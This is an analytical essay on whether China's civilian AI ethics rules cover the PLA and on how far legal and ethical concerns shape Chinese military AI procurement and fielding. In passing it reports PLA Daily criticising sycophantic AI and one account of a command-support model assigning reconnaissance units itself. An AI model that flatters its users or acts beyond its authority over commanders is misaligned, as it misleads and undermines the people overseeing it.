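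Civilian and military authorities share responsibility for weapons research. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) lists the powers of the State Council and the CMC separately. The CMC determines the armed forces' weapons and equipment, but it leads defence research and production jointly with the State Council, according to the translation in China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*. A company developing a drone may therefore answer to both civilian and military authorities, although the CMC decides whether the PLA gets it.

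Two statutes expressly address the boundary between civilian and military rules. Article 54 of the Data Security Law of 2021 directs the Central Military Commission (CMC) to write separate measures to protect military data "in accordance with this Law". The CMC makes the detailed rules but has to follow the statute. However, the clause concerns data security and does not address whether the targets on a military target list are lawful.

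The other statute is more relevant to weapons. It is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021; official English text in China Daily). Article 103 requires research institutions, universities, enterprises and public institutions to review the ethics of their scientific work. Article 116 leaves "other matters" of scientific progress that involve national defence to the State Council and the CMC.

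The word "other" suggests that the law's own articles, including the duty of ethics review, already apply to defence science, and that the two bodies deal only with matters those articles do not cover. This is probably the best statutory argument that ethics review covers weapons research, but it is an inference from one word, and Article 103 does not name the armed forces.

### What the documents cover

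China has no single AI code. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panoramic analysis of China's AI regulations"), Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, describe a system of ministry rules and lesser official documents built on general statutes about networks, data and personal information. These are the main texts on AI ethics and safety, along with the two statutes:

| Document | Legal force | Treatment of defence |
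|---|---|---|
| Governance principles, 2019 | None; an expert committee's advice | Not mentioned |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | None; the same committee's advice | Not mentioned; Article 2 covers "other related institutions" |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Statute | Article 54 leaves military data to the CMC |
| Scientific and Technological Progress Law, in force 2022 | Statute | Article 116 leaves "other" defence matters to the State Council and the CMC |
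| Opinions on science and technology ethics, 2022 | Party and government policy | Not mentioned |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding ministry rules | Not mentioned; Article 2 covers only services to the public |
| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Binding administrative document, on trial | No exemption; a CMC body co-issued them; Article 52 names only civilian overseers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | None; technical guidance | Weapons appear as something that others might misuse AI to make |
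| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | Binding administrative document, on trial | No exemption; Article 33 names only civilian overseers |

The earliest documents are statements of values. The 2019 principles, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), favour AI that serves human well-being and reject its malicious use. The 2021 norms, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, call more specifically for AI to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend it at any time. The foreign ministry asked for nearly the same thing in its paper on military AI three months later, so the civilian and military texts share ideas even where they have no legal connection.

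The Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticised the norms for leaving "other related institutions" undefined. The phrase is broad enough to include an army. However, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* notes that the committee did not specify how the norms would be enforced, so including the military would have little practical effect.

The 2022 opinions carry more weight because the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued them together, though according to the translator's note in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), the draft was called "Guiding Opinions" and the final title makes the document less authoritative. Party members who break the rules face Party discipline as well as the law. PLA officers are generally Party members, so the Party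 could discipline them for unethical research even if no ministry had power over them.

But the opinions are hard to apply to weapons. They forbid any work unit, organisation or individual to carry out scientific activities that "cause harm to human life". Taken literally, this would ban developing artillery. The drafters can hardly have intended that, so they were probably not thinking about weapons.

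The generative AI measures of 2023 do not apply to the PLA because they cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. If a company sells a model as a public chatbot and also installs a copy on a closed PLA network, the measures apply only to the chatbot.

The rules on recommendation algorithms have a similar limit, because they bind providers of internet information services and so don't apply to a drone unit. The rules do cover "dispatch and decision-making" algorithms, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou, and a program that assigns couriers to orders has something in common with one that assigns drones to targets.

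The AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. This warning concerns terrorists and criminals rather than the PLA's own systems, and neither of the framework's two versions sets rules for the armed forces.

### The CMC's signature

The 2023 ethics review measures are the most interesting of these documents because the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission is one of their ten issuers. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) lists it beside the science, education and industry ministries. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, approved the measures beforehand. According to IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, the Party created this body in 2023 while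 pursuing closer integration of civilian and military science.

A military body would have little reason to sign rules that did not concern the military. Article 4 covers universities, research institutions, medical institutions and enterprises "among others", and a PLA laboratory is a research institution in the ordinary sense. An annex lists seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts, the last of which is developing highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health. An armed drone that selects its own targets fits this description, though the drafters may have been thinking of driverless cars.

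The supervision is entirely civilian, though. Article 52 of the science ministry's Chinese text assigns it to provincial departments and departments of the State Council, so a PLA laboratory that wanted an expert review would have no clear place to apply. Article 49 fits the military better, because it has an institution's superior department investigate suspected violations, and a PLA laboratory's superior is another part of the PLA. The measures might therefore bind PLA researchers without giving anyone outside the PLA the power to check on them.

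The Central Military Commission (CMC) may have signed the measures with medical research in mind, without considering weapons. The measures cover experiments on people and animals, stem cells and brain implants, and the PLA runs hospitals and medical universities that do medical research. The signature is evidence that the CMC accepts ethics review for some of its science, but it doesn't show whether that includes drones.

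The 2026 measures deal only with AI, and no military body issued them. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* gives the full list of issuers. Two civilian academies that issued the 2023 measures are also missing, while the central bank, the internet regulator and the planning commission have joined. The new list looks like one for regulating an industry, so the lack of a military issuer does not by itself show that the PLA withdrew. Article 35 of the Chinese text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), also refers any matter the new measures do not cover back to the 2023 measures, so any effect the CMC's signature had in 2023 continues.

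### A rescue drone that becomes a weapon

A hypothetical case shows where the civilian rules stop applying. A university laboratory builds a drone that searches flooded areas for stranded vehicles and decides for itself where to drop supplies. A state-owned arms company then hires the laboratory to adapt the drone to find and attack rocket launchers.

The rescue drone needs an ethics review because a mistake could kill people. The laboratory applies to the university's ethics committee and describes its algorithms, data, tests, funding and expected uses. Under the 2026 measures, the committee should ask whether the drone can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control it, and whether the logs are good enough to trace a failure. PLA engineers ask much the same questions about weapons. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.

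The committee is not very independent. Under the 2023 measures it needs at least seven members, including people from outside the university, and at least five must attend. Approval takes two-thirds of those present, which at the smallest meeting means four votes:

5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3

Four university employees could therefore approve a colleague's project over the objection of the only outsider.

The drone probably also needs the second review because it is highly autonomous. China Electronics News, a trade newspaper, lists highly autonomous systems among three kinds of AI research that require one. A university directly under a central ministry applies to the relevant department in Beijing, while others apply to their province. Reviewers then re-examine the project, generally at least every six months. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* compares this continuing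 oversight to the regulation of medicines.

The arms contract changes the drone's purpose and its risks. Under Article 17, the project head must report such changes, so the laboratory is formally required to return to the committee. The measures give the committee no power to reject the project for having a military customer.

However, the review would suit weapons badly. The committee must ask whether the project promotes human well-being, but need not ask whether the drone can tell an ambulance from a launcher or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. It must include someone with legal expertise, but that person may know only patent and privacy law. The committee could well approve a weapon that is controllable and keeps excellent logs, even though using it on most roads would be unlawful.

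Secrecy may prevent even this review. Under the 2015 rules on scientific secrecy, *科学技术保密规定*, only a limited group of people may know a state scientific secret. Article 8 of the 2023 measures requires committee members to protect any secrets they learn, which implies that some committees will handle them. Under Article 3, work involving national security and state secrets should follow the relevant laws and regulations, but the article doesn't specify whether a secret project needs a committee with security clearance, a different kind of review or none. After approval, the university should also enter the drone's implementation plan in a national register, which it could hardly do with a secret weapon unless the register has a classified section.

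As an enterprise, the arms company has its own duty of review, but it may recognise the university's review instead of repeating it. This is sensible when both projects are civilian. Here, though, the company might rely on the committee's approval of a rescue drone to cover a weapon. That would misuse the provision, since the weapon is a different project, but outsiders might not notice.

A state-owned arms company would normally apply to a State Council department for the second review. The industry ministry, which led the 2026 measures, also oversees the agency that regulates China's defence industry. The government could therefore extend ethics review to weapons companies without giving any ministry authority over the PLA. Outsiders would probably not know if it had already done so, because the projects are secret.

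Even for civilian work, China's ethics review system is new and uneven. Xia, Wang and Ge (2026) surveyed 313 Chinese institutions for *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* ("Building the capacity of innovators to govern science and technology ethics") and found that ethics review was not very effective and that companies in particular needed to improve. A private company with a defence contract might have an ethics committee that has never rejected anything. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began a pilot programme for AI ethics review in May 2026, in regions that already host national AI pilot zones.

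Civilian review ends when the PLA takes delivery of the drone, and any later check on the weapon, including an Article 36 review, is a matter for the military. The measures govern research and development, so they do not cover a commander's decision to send the drone down a particular road. They also apply only to activities in mainland China, a limit that the translator's note in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* explains for the draft.

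If the laboratory still updates the software every month under the contract, that work is university research and development, so the university's committee should in principle keep reviewing it. The committee has no role if PLA engineers retrain the software themselves.

### Exemption or unpublished rules

People commonly take the gap in the civilian rules to mean either that the armed forces are exempt or that the PLA has its own secret rules. Both could be true, because the PLA could be exempt from the ministries' rules and still have to follow the CMC's.

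There is a strong case that the ministries' rules exempt the PLA, since all the named overseers are civilian and a literal reading of the 2022 opinions would make weapons research impossible. "Exemption" is slightly misleading, though, because it suggests that the ministries chose not to cover the PLA, when they had no power to do so. That the rules don't mention the PLA is therefore very little evidence of what Chinese leaders think it should be allowed to do.

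The CMC may have unpublished rules on military AI, though this is inferred mostly from how it works. It has kept other important rules secret, including its 2005 guidelines on the three warfares. An army that buys missiles and drones must have procedures for testing them, and some of these probably cover software. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission signed the civilian rules on ethics review, so it knows that system and could have copied it for military laboratories.

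All of this makes secret rules plausible, but it doesn't show that they exist or that they cover more than whether weapons work. A procedure that checks whether a drone hits its target 99 percent of the time is a rule about military AI, but it is not an ethics review. Metcalf and Kania found no public PLA policy, but they searched before the 2023 measures, so their searches don't rule out a newer one. The CMC's signature on those measures is the clearest published link between it and an ethics review system that covers AI.

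There is some indirect evidence that the PLA has no full set of secret rules on the ethics of AI weapons. When Yuan, Ma and Yue called in the PLA's newspaper in July 2025 for "ethical and legal research" on humanoid robots, they wrote as if the questions were still open. The newspaper might print fewer such calls if full rules existed, but the three may not have known of them or may have been unable to mention them. The PLA probably has technical and safety rules for particular weapons but no developed system of ethics review, though this is a guess based on thin evidence.

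China could partly settle whether civilian AI rules reach the military without revealing secrets. If the legislature passes a general AI law, it could follow the wording of the Data Security Law and require the CMC to write separate measures on military AI in accordance with the new law. The measures could remain secret, but outsiders would know that the CMC had a legal duty to write them and which principles it had to follow.

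### The European exclusion

Like China, the European Union exempts the armed forces from its civilian AI rules. Article 2(3) of its AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever makes them. One reason is that member states remain responsible for their own defence, much as the CMC, rather than the State Council, commands the PLA.

The EU's AI Act explicitly excludes military AI and explains how to treat systems with both military and civilian uses. If a European company sold the drone for both rescue and combat, the Act would cover the drone. It would not cover a version made only for combat, unless somebody later used that version for civilian rescue work. Chinese rules contain no comparable test, so the university in the example has to work out for itself whether its review still applies after it signs the arms contract.

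The Chinese measures also go further than the AI Act by covering research, whereas the AI Act generally leaves out research and development before a system reaches the market. If the Chinese measures applied fully to defence work, they could catch a dangerous weapon while it was still in the laboratory. The AI Act would not do that even if the EU removed its military exclusion.

The larger difference is that some Western governments publish ethical guidance for their own armed forces. France's defence ethics committee issued a public opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in 2021, and the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Critics can judge the armed forces' conduct against these texts, though the texts don't prove that French or American weapons are any safer, and the Pentagon's current leaders seem impatient with such restraints. For the PLA, the nearest public equivalents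 are promises by China's diplomats, who have no authority over the PLA's weapons.

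## Whether these concerns change what the PLA does

Warnings about military AI have influenced the PLA only if it has changed its rules, its weapons or its conduct because of them. Such a change could take several forms:

- Binding rules: the CMC orders units to keep people in control of intelligent weapons, or forbids certain uses.
- Legal review: lawyers check a weapon before the PLA adopts it, and can restrict or block it.
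- Design and test requirements: the PLA makes developers build in safeguards, such as a recall signal, and prove that they work.
- Training: soldiers learn how the law of war applies to the weapons they operate.
- Fielding: the PLA delays a weapon, buys fewer, or limits where units may use it.

The reason for a change matters too, since every army tests its drones, whether or not its officers think about ethics. Evidence of influence is therefore strong if it shows that a concern changed a weapon or how units use it. It is moderate if the PLA does something that would protect civilians or keep people in control, but its reasons are unclear. It is weak if it consists only of general duties and statements.

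### Binding rules

The evidence that these concerns have influenced binding rules is weak. China's National Defense Law affirms the duty to observe the treaties that China has joined, and Chinese military standards and directives refer to the principles of humanitarian law, as Mako reports in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026). These texts are too general to settle most questions about intelligent weapons. For example, a drone unit that expects jamming can't determine from them whether it may launch at all, and the PLA has published no rule that settles the question. The civilian ethics measures give no outsider the power to check on the PLA.

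An army can also set a standard through its practices, which can matter as much as written rules. Qiao-Franco and Bode study Chinese practices of human–machine interaction. If every PLA drone held fire when it lost the link to its operator, the PLA would in effect have a rule against unsupervised attacks. The weapons are therefore evidence of the PLA's standards, but outsiders mostly see them at parades and demonstrations, which don't show how they behave when the link is jammed.

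### Legal review and Mako's assessment

Mako's article, published in June 2026, is the most direct attempt to judge whether Chinese arms makers take the law of war into account. His benchmark is "compliance by design", which requires developers to turn distinction, proportionality, precautions and the ban on unnecessary suffering into technical features early in a weapon's development, and to keep auditable records. For example, a drone might have software that aborts an attack when it detects a bus, and a log of why it did or didn't abort. Mako takes the benchmark from Western programmes, especially American ones, in which lawyers advise developers and review the weapon repeatedly as it changes.

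He finds that China falls short. Unlike many Western states, it publishes no detailed procedures for Article 36 reviews, and whatever reviews it conducts are opaque to outsiders. He examines two kinds of system.

Chinese manufacturers advertise precision and human control in armed drones built for export, such as the Wing Loong II and the CH-4. Exporters need a licence, and buyers must certify who will use the drones and for what. But Mako found little public evidence that designers had included automated target discrimination, abort functions or auditable checks on proportionality from the start. Any missing safeguards matter in practice because Chinese armed drones have reached more than a dozen conflict zones.

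He found little public information on legal checks in the earliest design phases of AI-enabled targeting systems. Some programmes reportedly keep a person in the loop for the final decision to attack. He thinks the emphasis is on the speed of the sensors.

Mako attributes the shortfall to the structure of the industry. A few huge state-owned firms design most of the PLA's equipment under the direction of Party committees, and they receive technology from universities and private companies under the policy of "military-civil fusion". He concedes that this centralised system could, in theory, impose one legal standard on everyone, but argues that in practice AI developers are under pressure to put speed ahead of safeguards.

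The argument about incentives is reasonable, but his conclusion that legal obligations "are subordinated" to modernisation goes further than his evidence. He relies on public documents, and he would have found much the same documents if PLA lawyers reviewed every weapon in secret. His finding is more persuasive for exports, because a company that had built an abort function into a drone would have some reason to mention it to customers. (Some customers may not care.)

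Mako's benchmark also goes beyond Article 36, which does not require auditable proportionality software, so a Chinese drone could pass a proper legal review and still fail his test. He acknowledges that not all Western systems are transparent or compliant, and US companies are still developing some of the features he looks for.

Mako cites no case in which a Chinese lawyer restricted or stopped an intelligent weapon. China has had a duty to review new weapons since it ratified Protocol I in 1983, but the evidence that this duty has affected any AI weapon is weak.

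### Design and test requirements

Contracts are better evidence than articles, because the PLA pays for them. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a broad definition of AI that included drones, data processing and test equipment. Several of the contracts they describe concern testing:

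- Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to develop a module that analyses uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, along with an environment for verification. (Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error.) McFaul and colleagues think the project will probably help assess how robust certain systems are.
- Tsinghua University won one for software that generates adversarial virtual targets for drones, which may help to stress-test their targeting.
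- A maker of military drones won one for a set of measures to verify how well the sensors on its Rainbow-4 drone perform.
- Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", more than four times the average for a research institution.

These contracts show that the PLA pays outsiders to find faults in military AI. They match what Chinese engineers had recommended in the journal articles that Bresnick studied, though that advice may not have prompted them. They don't show that anybody tested for harm to civilians. "Verification" may only mean checking that a camera can see far enough, and developers can use virtual targets to train a drone either to find hidden launchers or to avoid hitting ambulances.

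McFaul and colleagues did not count the contracts by purpose, so their study does not show what share were for testing. Their keywords include "explainability", "traceability" and "human in the loop", but no terms for law or ethics. A contract for legal advice on a drone would therefore turn up only if its notice also contained a technical keyword. They also translate 人在回路上, "human on the loop", as "human in the loop", so a count of the English phrase would combine human supervision with human approval.

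*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines an earlier stage of procurement, using more than 9,000 public requests in which the PLA asked companies to propose AI-related products. Some set exact limits on error, including one for security cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. Another request, for software that detects faked images and videos, specifies three benchmark datasets.

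The PLA can therefore write measurable requirements into its public requests. A similar limit on how often a drone may mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one would be strong evidence that these concerns influence the PLA. Probasco and colleagues report no requirement of this kind. The closest item they mention is technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. This improves accuracy but need not protect civilians, because a sensor designed to detect vehicles would not filter out a bus as clutter.

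However, their study was unlikely to find such a limit, because it largely leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles and none of the requests was for a major weapon system. Requirements for such systems are probably classified.

Many of the requests allow only three to six months for delivery. A team could hardly test a targeting system across many kinds of weather, terrain and deception in that time. But Probasco and colleagues think many requests are for prototypes, and a short deadline for a prototype is harmless if the product is thoroughly tested before the PLA fields it. They could not tell which products the PLA adopted or how well those products worked.

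The evidence that the PLA requires testing is moderate. The evidence that it tests for compliance with the law of war is weak.

### Training in the law of war

Protocol I requires China to include the law of war in military instruction and to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The PLA does teach the subject, as Chung Yung-fu reported in 2007 and ISDP in 2013.

Both studies predate the PLA's push for intelligentized warfare, so they can't show what drone operators learn now. A soldier may be able to recite the rule on proportionality but not know what to do when software identifies a target with 90 percent confidence and a bus is nearby.

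The PLA could easily adapt exercises it already runs. In the drills that Defense One described, a drone regiment practised telling real targets from fake ones. If instructors added an ambulance and failed any crew that attacked it, the same drill would teach the legal principle of distinction. They could also jam the drone's link halfway through to see whether the crew had set safe limits before launch. An exercise like this would be strong evidence that these concerns influence the PLA. The older studies are only weak evidence, because they show a general duty and practice with no known connection to AI.

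### Delayed or limited fielding

In September 2025 the PLA paraded unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. A government chooses what to display in a parade, so this one doesn't show whether the aircraft's autonomy works or whether units may use it in combat.

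Two more recent examples come from Mako. The Hongdu GJ-11 "Sharp Sword", a stealthy drone meant to accompany piloted aircraft, has reached operational testing. It is supposed to be highly autonomous in navigation, electronic warfare and strike missions. In March 2026, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated Atlas, a swarm system in which one operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones. The company claimed that the drones' algorithms could tell targets apart, divide up tasks, adjust the formation and carry out precision strikes autonomously.

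The number of drones matters for human control. Suppose that each drone finds one target within the same ten minutes, and that the operator has to approve every attack:

600 seconds ÷ 96 = 6.25 seconds per target

An operator could click "confirm" in six seconds but could hardly check whether a refugee bus was nearby. More realistically, she would approve targets in groups, supervise and intervene occasionally, or set limits before launch. Any of these could satisfy a loose definition of human control. Atlas's design is unsuited to careful approval of each strike unless the operator has a large staff or the drones find very few targets.

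The manufacturer's demonstration of Atlas does not prove that the PLA has bought the system, though. Separate evidence that the PLA wants something similar comes from the study by Probasco and colleagues, in which one request was for simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne assets over more than 200 miles.

China's exported drones are mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. Mako attributes this to market demand and operational needs rather than legal caution, and he expects China to export more autonomous systems.

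The PLA has also been testing AI in command posts. Researchers linked to the National University of Defense Technology built a "digital chief of staff", a language model connected to a changing map of the battlefield. It picks out the information a commander most needs and lacks. In a simulated amphibious landing, they compared it with five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. The system made the command team's decision cycle 43 percent faster and recalled vital data with more than 90 percent accuracy despite jammed communications, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, which drew on the South China Morning Post.

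At one point the system detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move and identified that the location of the enemy's reserves was unknown. Digi24 reports that the system recommended sending reconnaissance units to find the reserves, while La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that it assigned the units itself. Only Digi24's version clearly fits PLA Daily's assurances that commanders make the decisions, because a commander can ignore a recommendation.

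The developers admitted that the system depends heavily on historical data and struggles with unprecedented situations. It also has a "cold start" problem, meaning it has little to work from when a commander is new or has no recorded decisions. The PLA has reportedly integrated it into battalion command anyway, although these faults may have limited what commanders use it for.

There is no clear public case in which the PLA delayed or restricted an intelligent weapon because of the concerns its writers raise. Such a case would be hard to detect, because outsiders may never learn of a secret project that the PLA cancels for legal reasons.

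### Calls to go faster

Meanwhile, senior figures and official publications have kept asking for more military AI. In *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, Liu reports that a 2026 PLA Daily commentary cited the US-Israeli campaign against Iran to argue that the PLA must integrate AI faster. According to the commentary, this was the first war in which an armed force had used AI throughout its operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning and assessing results. The writer concluded that this had "validated" AI's military value and called rapid change "inevitable".

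The commentary is awkward for China's diplomacy because its writer evidently saw the campaign that had prompted Jiang Bin's warning about algorithms as something to learn from as well as condemn. The two positions are compatible, though, because the commentary mainly recommended better situational awareness and early warning, not weapons that attack without approval.

In July Xi Jinping called for wider use of autonomous control and AI in defence during a Politburo study session on modernising the armed forces, according to InternetUA, citing Bloomberg. In August the journal *China Military Science* published two articles on military AI. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian called for automating decisions in real time and predicted that fairly small investments could bring large strategic gains. In the other, a group from the Army Engineering University and the National University of Defense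 Technology recommended that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans. The PLA's leading theorists thus want AI to speed up command, but they do not all describe the commander's role the same way.

Procurement was already growing before these appeals. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 contract notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent (they report 16 percent). The total value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent.

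The PLA may still be listening to warnings, since its newspaper attacked sycophantic AI, as Liu reported, only a month before Xi's speech. An army can want AI quickly and also want it to work, but these aims conflict when an officer has to decide whether to spend another year testing a system that is ready for a demonstration but not for combat. He can quote Xi's speech to support speed. To support delay, he could cite Xi's remark to Trump in November that AI should remain under human control, although Xi was engaging in diplomacy rather than instructing the PLA.

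### Rival explanations of caution

The PLA could have several reasons for the caution it does show, such as keeping a person in the loop for the final decision in some programmes. It may want to obey the law and spare civilians. The Party may not want to hand authority to software. Commanders may think the technology doesn't work well enough, or fear that it will start or widen a war.

These explanations often predict the same behaviour. A drone that attacks buses at random and can't be recalled is a bad weapon on every one of them. They differ in cases where only one of the worries applies:

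| Hypothetical case | Law and ethics | Party control | Unreliable technology | Fear of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a war, accurate drones that headquarters can recall attack army trucks in a crowded city | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| In a war, a reliable underwater vehicle hunts warships far from civilians, out of contact with its operators | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Allow |
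| In a war, recallable drones waste many of their attacks on decoys at a front without civilians | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Allow |
| In peacetime, a reliable armed vessel under close supervision patrols near American warships | Allow | Allow | Allow | Restrict |

Several motives can operate together, but the explanations lead to different predictions. If the PLA is cautious because the technology is unreliable, its caution should fade as the technology improves. If it is cautious because of the law, better recognition software should lead it to use drones more freely, but it should still forbid attacks that would kill too many civilians.

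The PLA doesn't publish decisions of the kind in the table, so the comparison relies on indirect evidence, which best fits the technological explanation. The PLA pays for verification, buys many small prototypes, and publishes warnings about bad data and sycophantic models, while its leaders ask for more AI. This evidence supports the explanation only moderately, because an army with no caution at all would also buy and test prototypes.

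The evidence is mixed on whether Party control holds back autonomy in the PLA. Metcalf expected that it would, but distrust of officers can also lead the Party to favour software. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust may partly explain the PLA's interest in AI that supports decisions. Atlas, for example, reduces the number of people the Party has to trust. If each operator could control four drones, a swarm of 96 would need 24 trusted operators, whereas Atlas needs one.

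Lim suggests that Xi may be betting that AI can make up for the damage his own political controls have done to the PLA. Lim cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts are permanently filled, according to a summary of his article by the Ukrainian agency UNIAN. If Xi is making that bet, political distrust is a reason to adopt AI faster in headquarters, even if it is still a reason to keep weapons under tight control. The vacancies could also slow the adoption of new weapons for a reason unrelated to concerns about AI, because acting commanders may not want to approve anything risky.

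Fear of escalation is most visible at the nuclear level, where Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and much less visible elsewhere. The PLA has asked companies for systems that gather global news and social media, predict political events and help planners respond. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such systems could increase the risk of miscalculation, which Chinese scholars also fear. An army that gave this fear priority would probably hesitate more to buy them, or at least demand evidence that they work in a crisis.

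Of the possible influences on what the PLA does, law and ethics have the least public evidence behind them. The writers who raise legal objections appear sincere, and some of them publish in the PLA's own newspaper. But none of the known contracts, requests or demonstrations includes a feature that makes sense only as a legal safeguard. The PLA may have such features in classified weapons that outsiders cannot see.

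### What secrecy could hide

One reason to think the PLA has real safeguards is that its commanders want weapons they can control. This gives them a strong incentive to demand recall signals, limits on where a drone can fly, and tests before deployment. A treaty also requires China to review its weapons, but not to publish the results. Both sets of procurement documents omit the requirements for major weapons, where safeguards would matter most. And because the arms industry is centralised, the CMC could impose a safeguard on every manufacturer with one secret order.

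However, China would benefit from showing at least some of its safeguards. Its diplomats want to look responsible, and the PLA's doctrine of legal warfare calls for winning support by appearing lawful. The government could describe who reviews weapons, and at what stage, without revealing how the weapons work. The PLA has already been open about matters that seem more sensitive than an outline of its legal reviews, publishing requests for deepfake tools, offensive space technology and ways to interfere with satellite signals.

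How much the silence proves depends on how likely the PLA would be to publish if it had something to show. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking it 50 percent likely that PLA lawyers review intelligent weapons. If they do, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the PLA would have published an account of it by now. Having seen no account, she should lower her estimate only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 percent

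If she thought the PLA would have published with 80 percent probability, the silence would be far more damaging:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent

How much the PLA's silence about a safeguard reveals depends on whether an enemy could exploit the details. The PLA would keep the workings of a drone's recall signal secret because an enemy who knew them might be able to imitate the signal, so silence about it reveals almost nothing. The same is true of test results, which would show an enemy where a weapon is weak. A description of the lawyers' role in weapons reviews would probably be less useful to an enemy, so China's silence on that subject is a modest reason to doubt that the lawyers have much influence.
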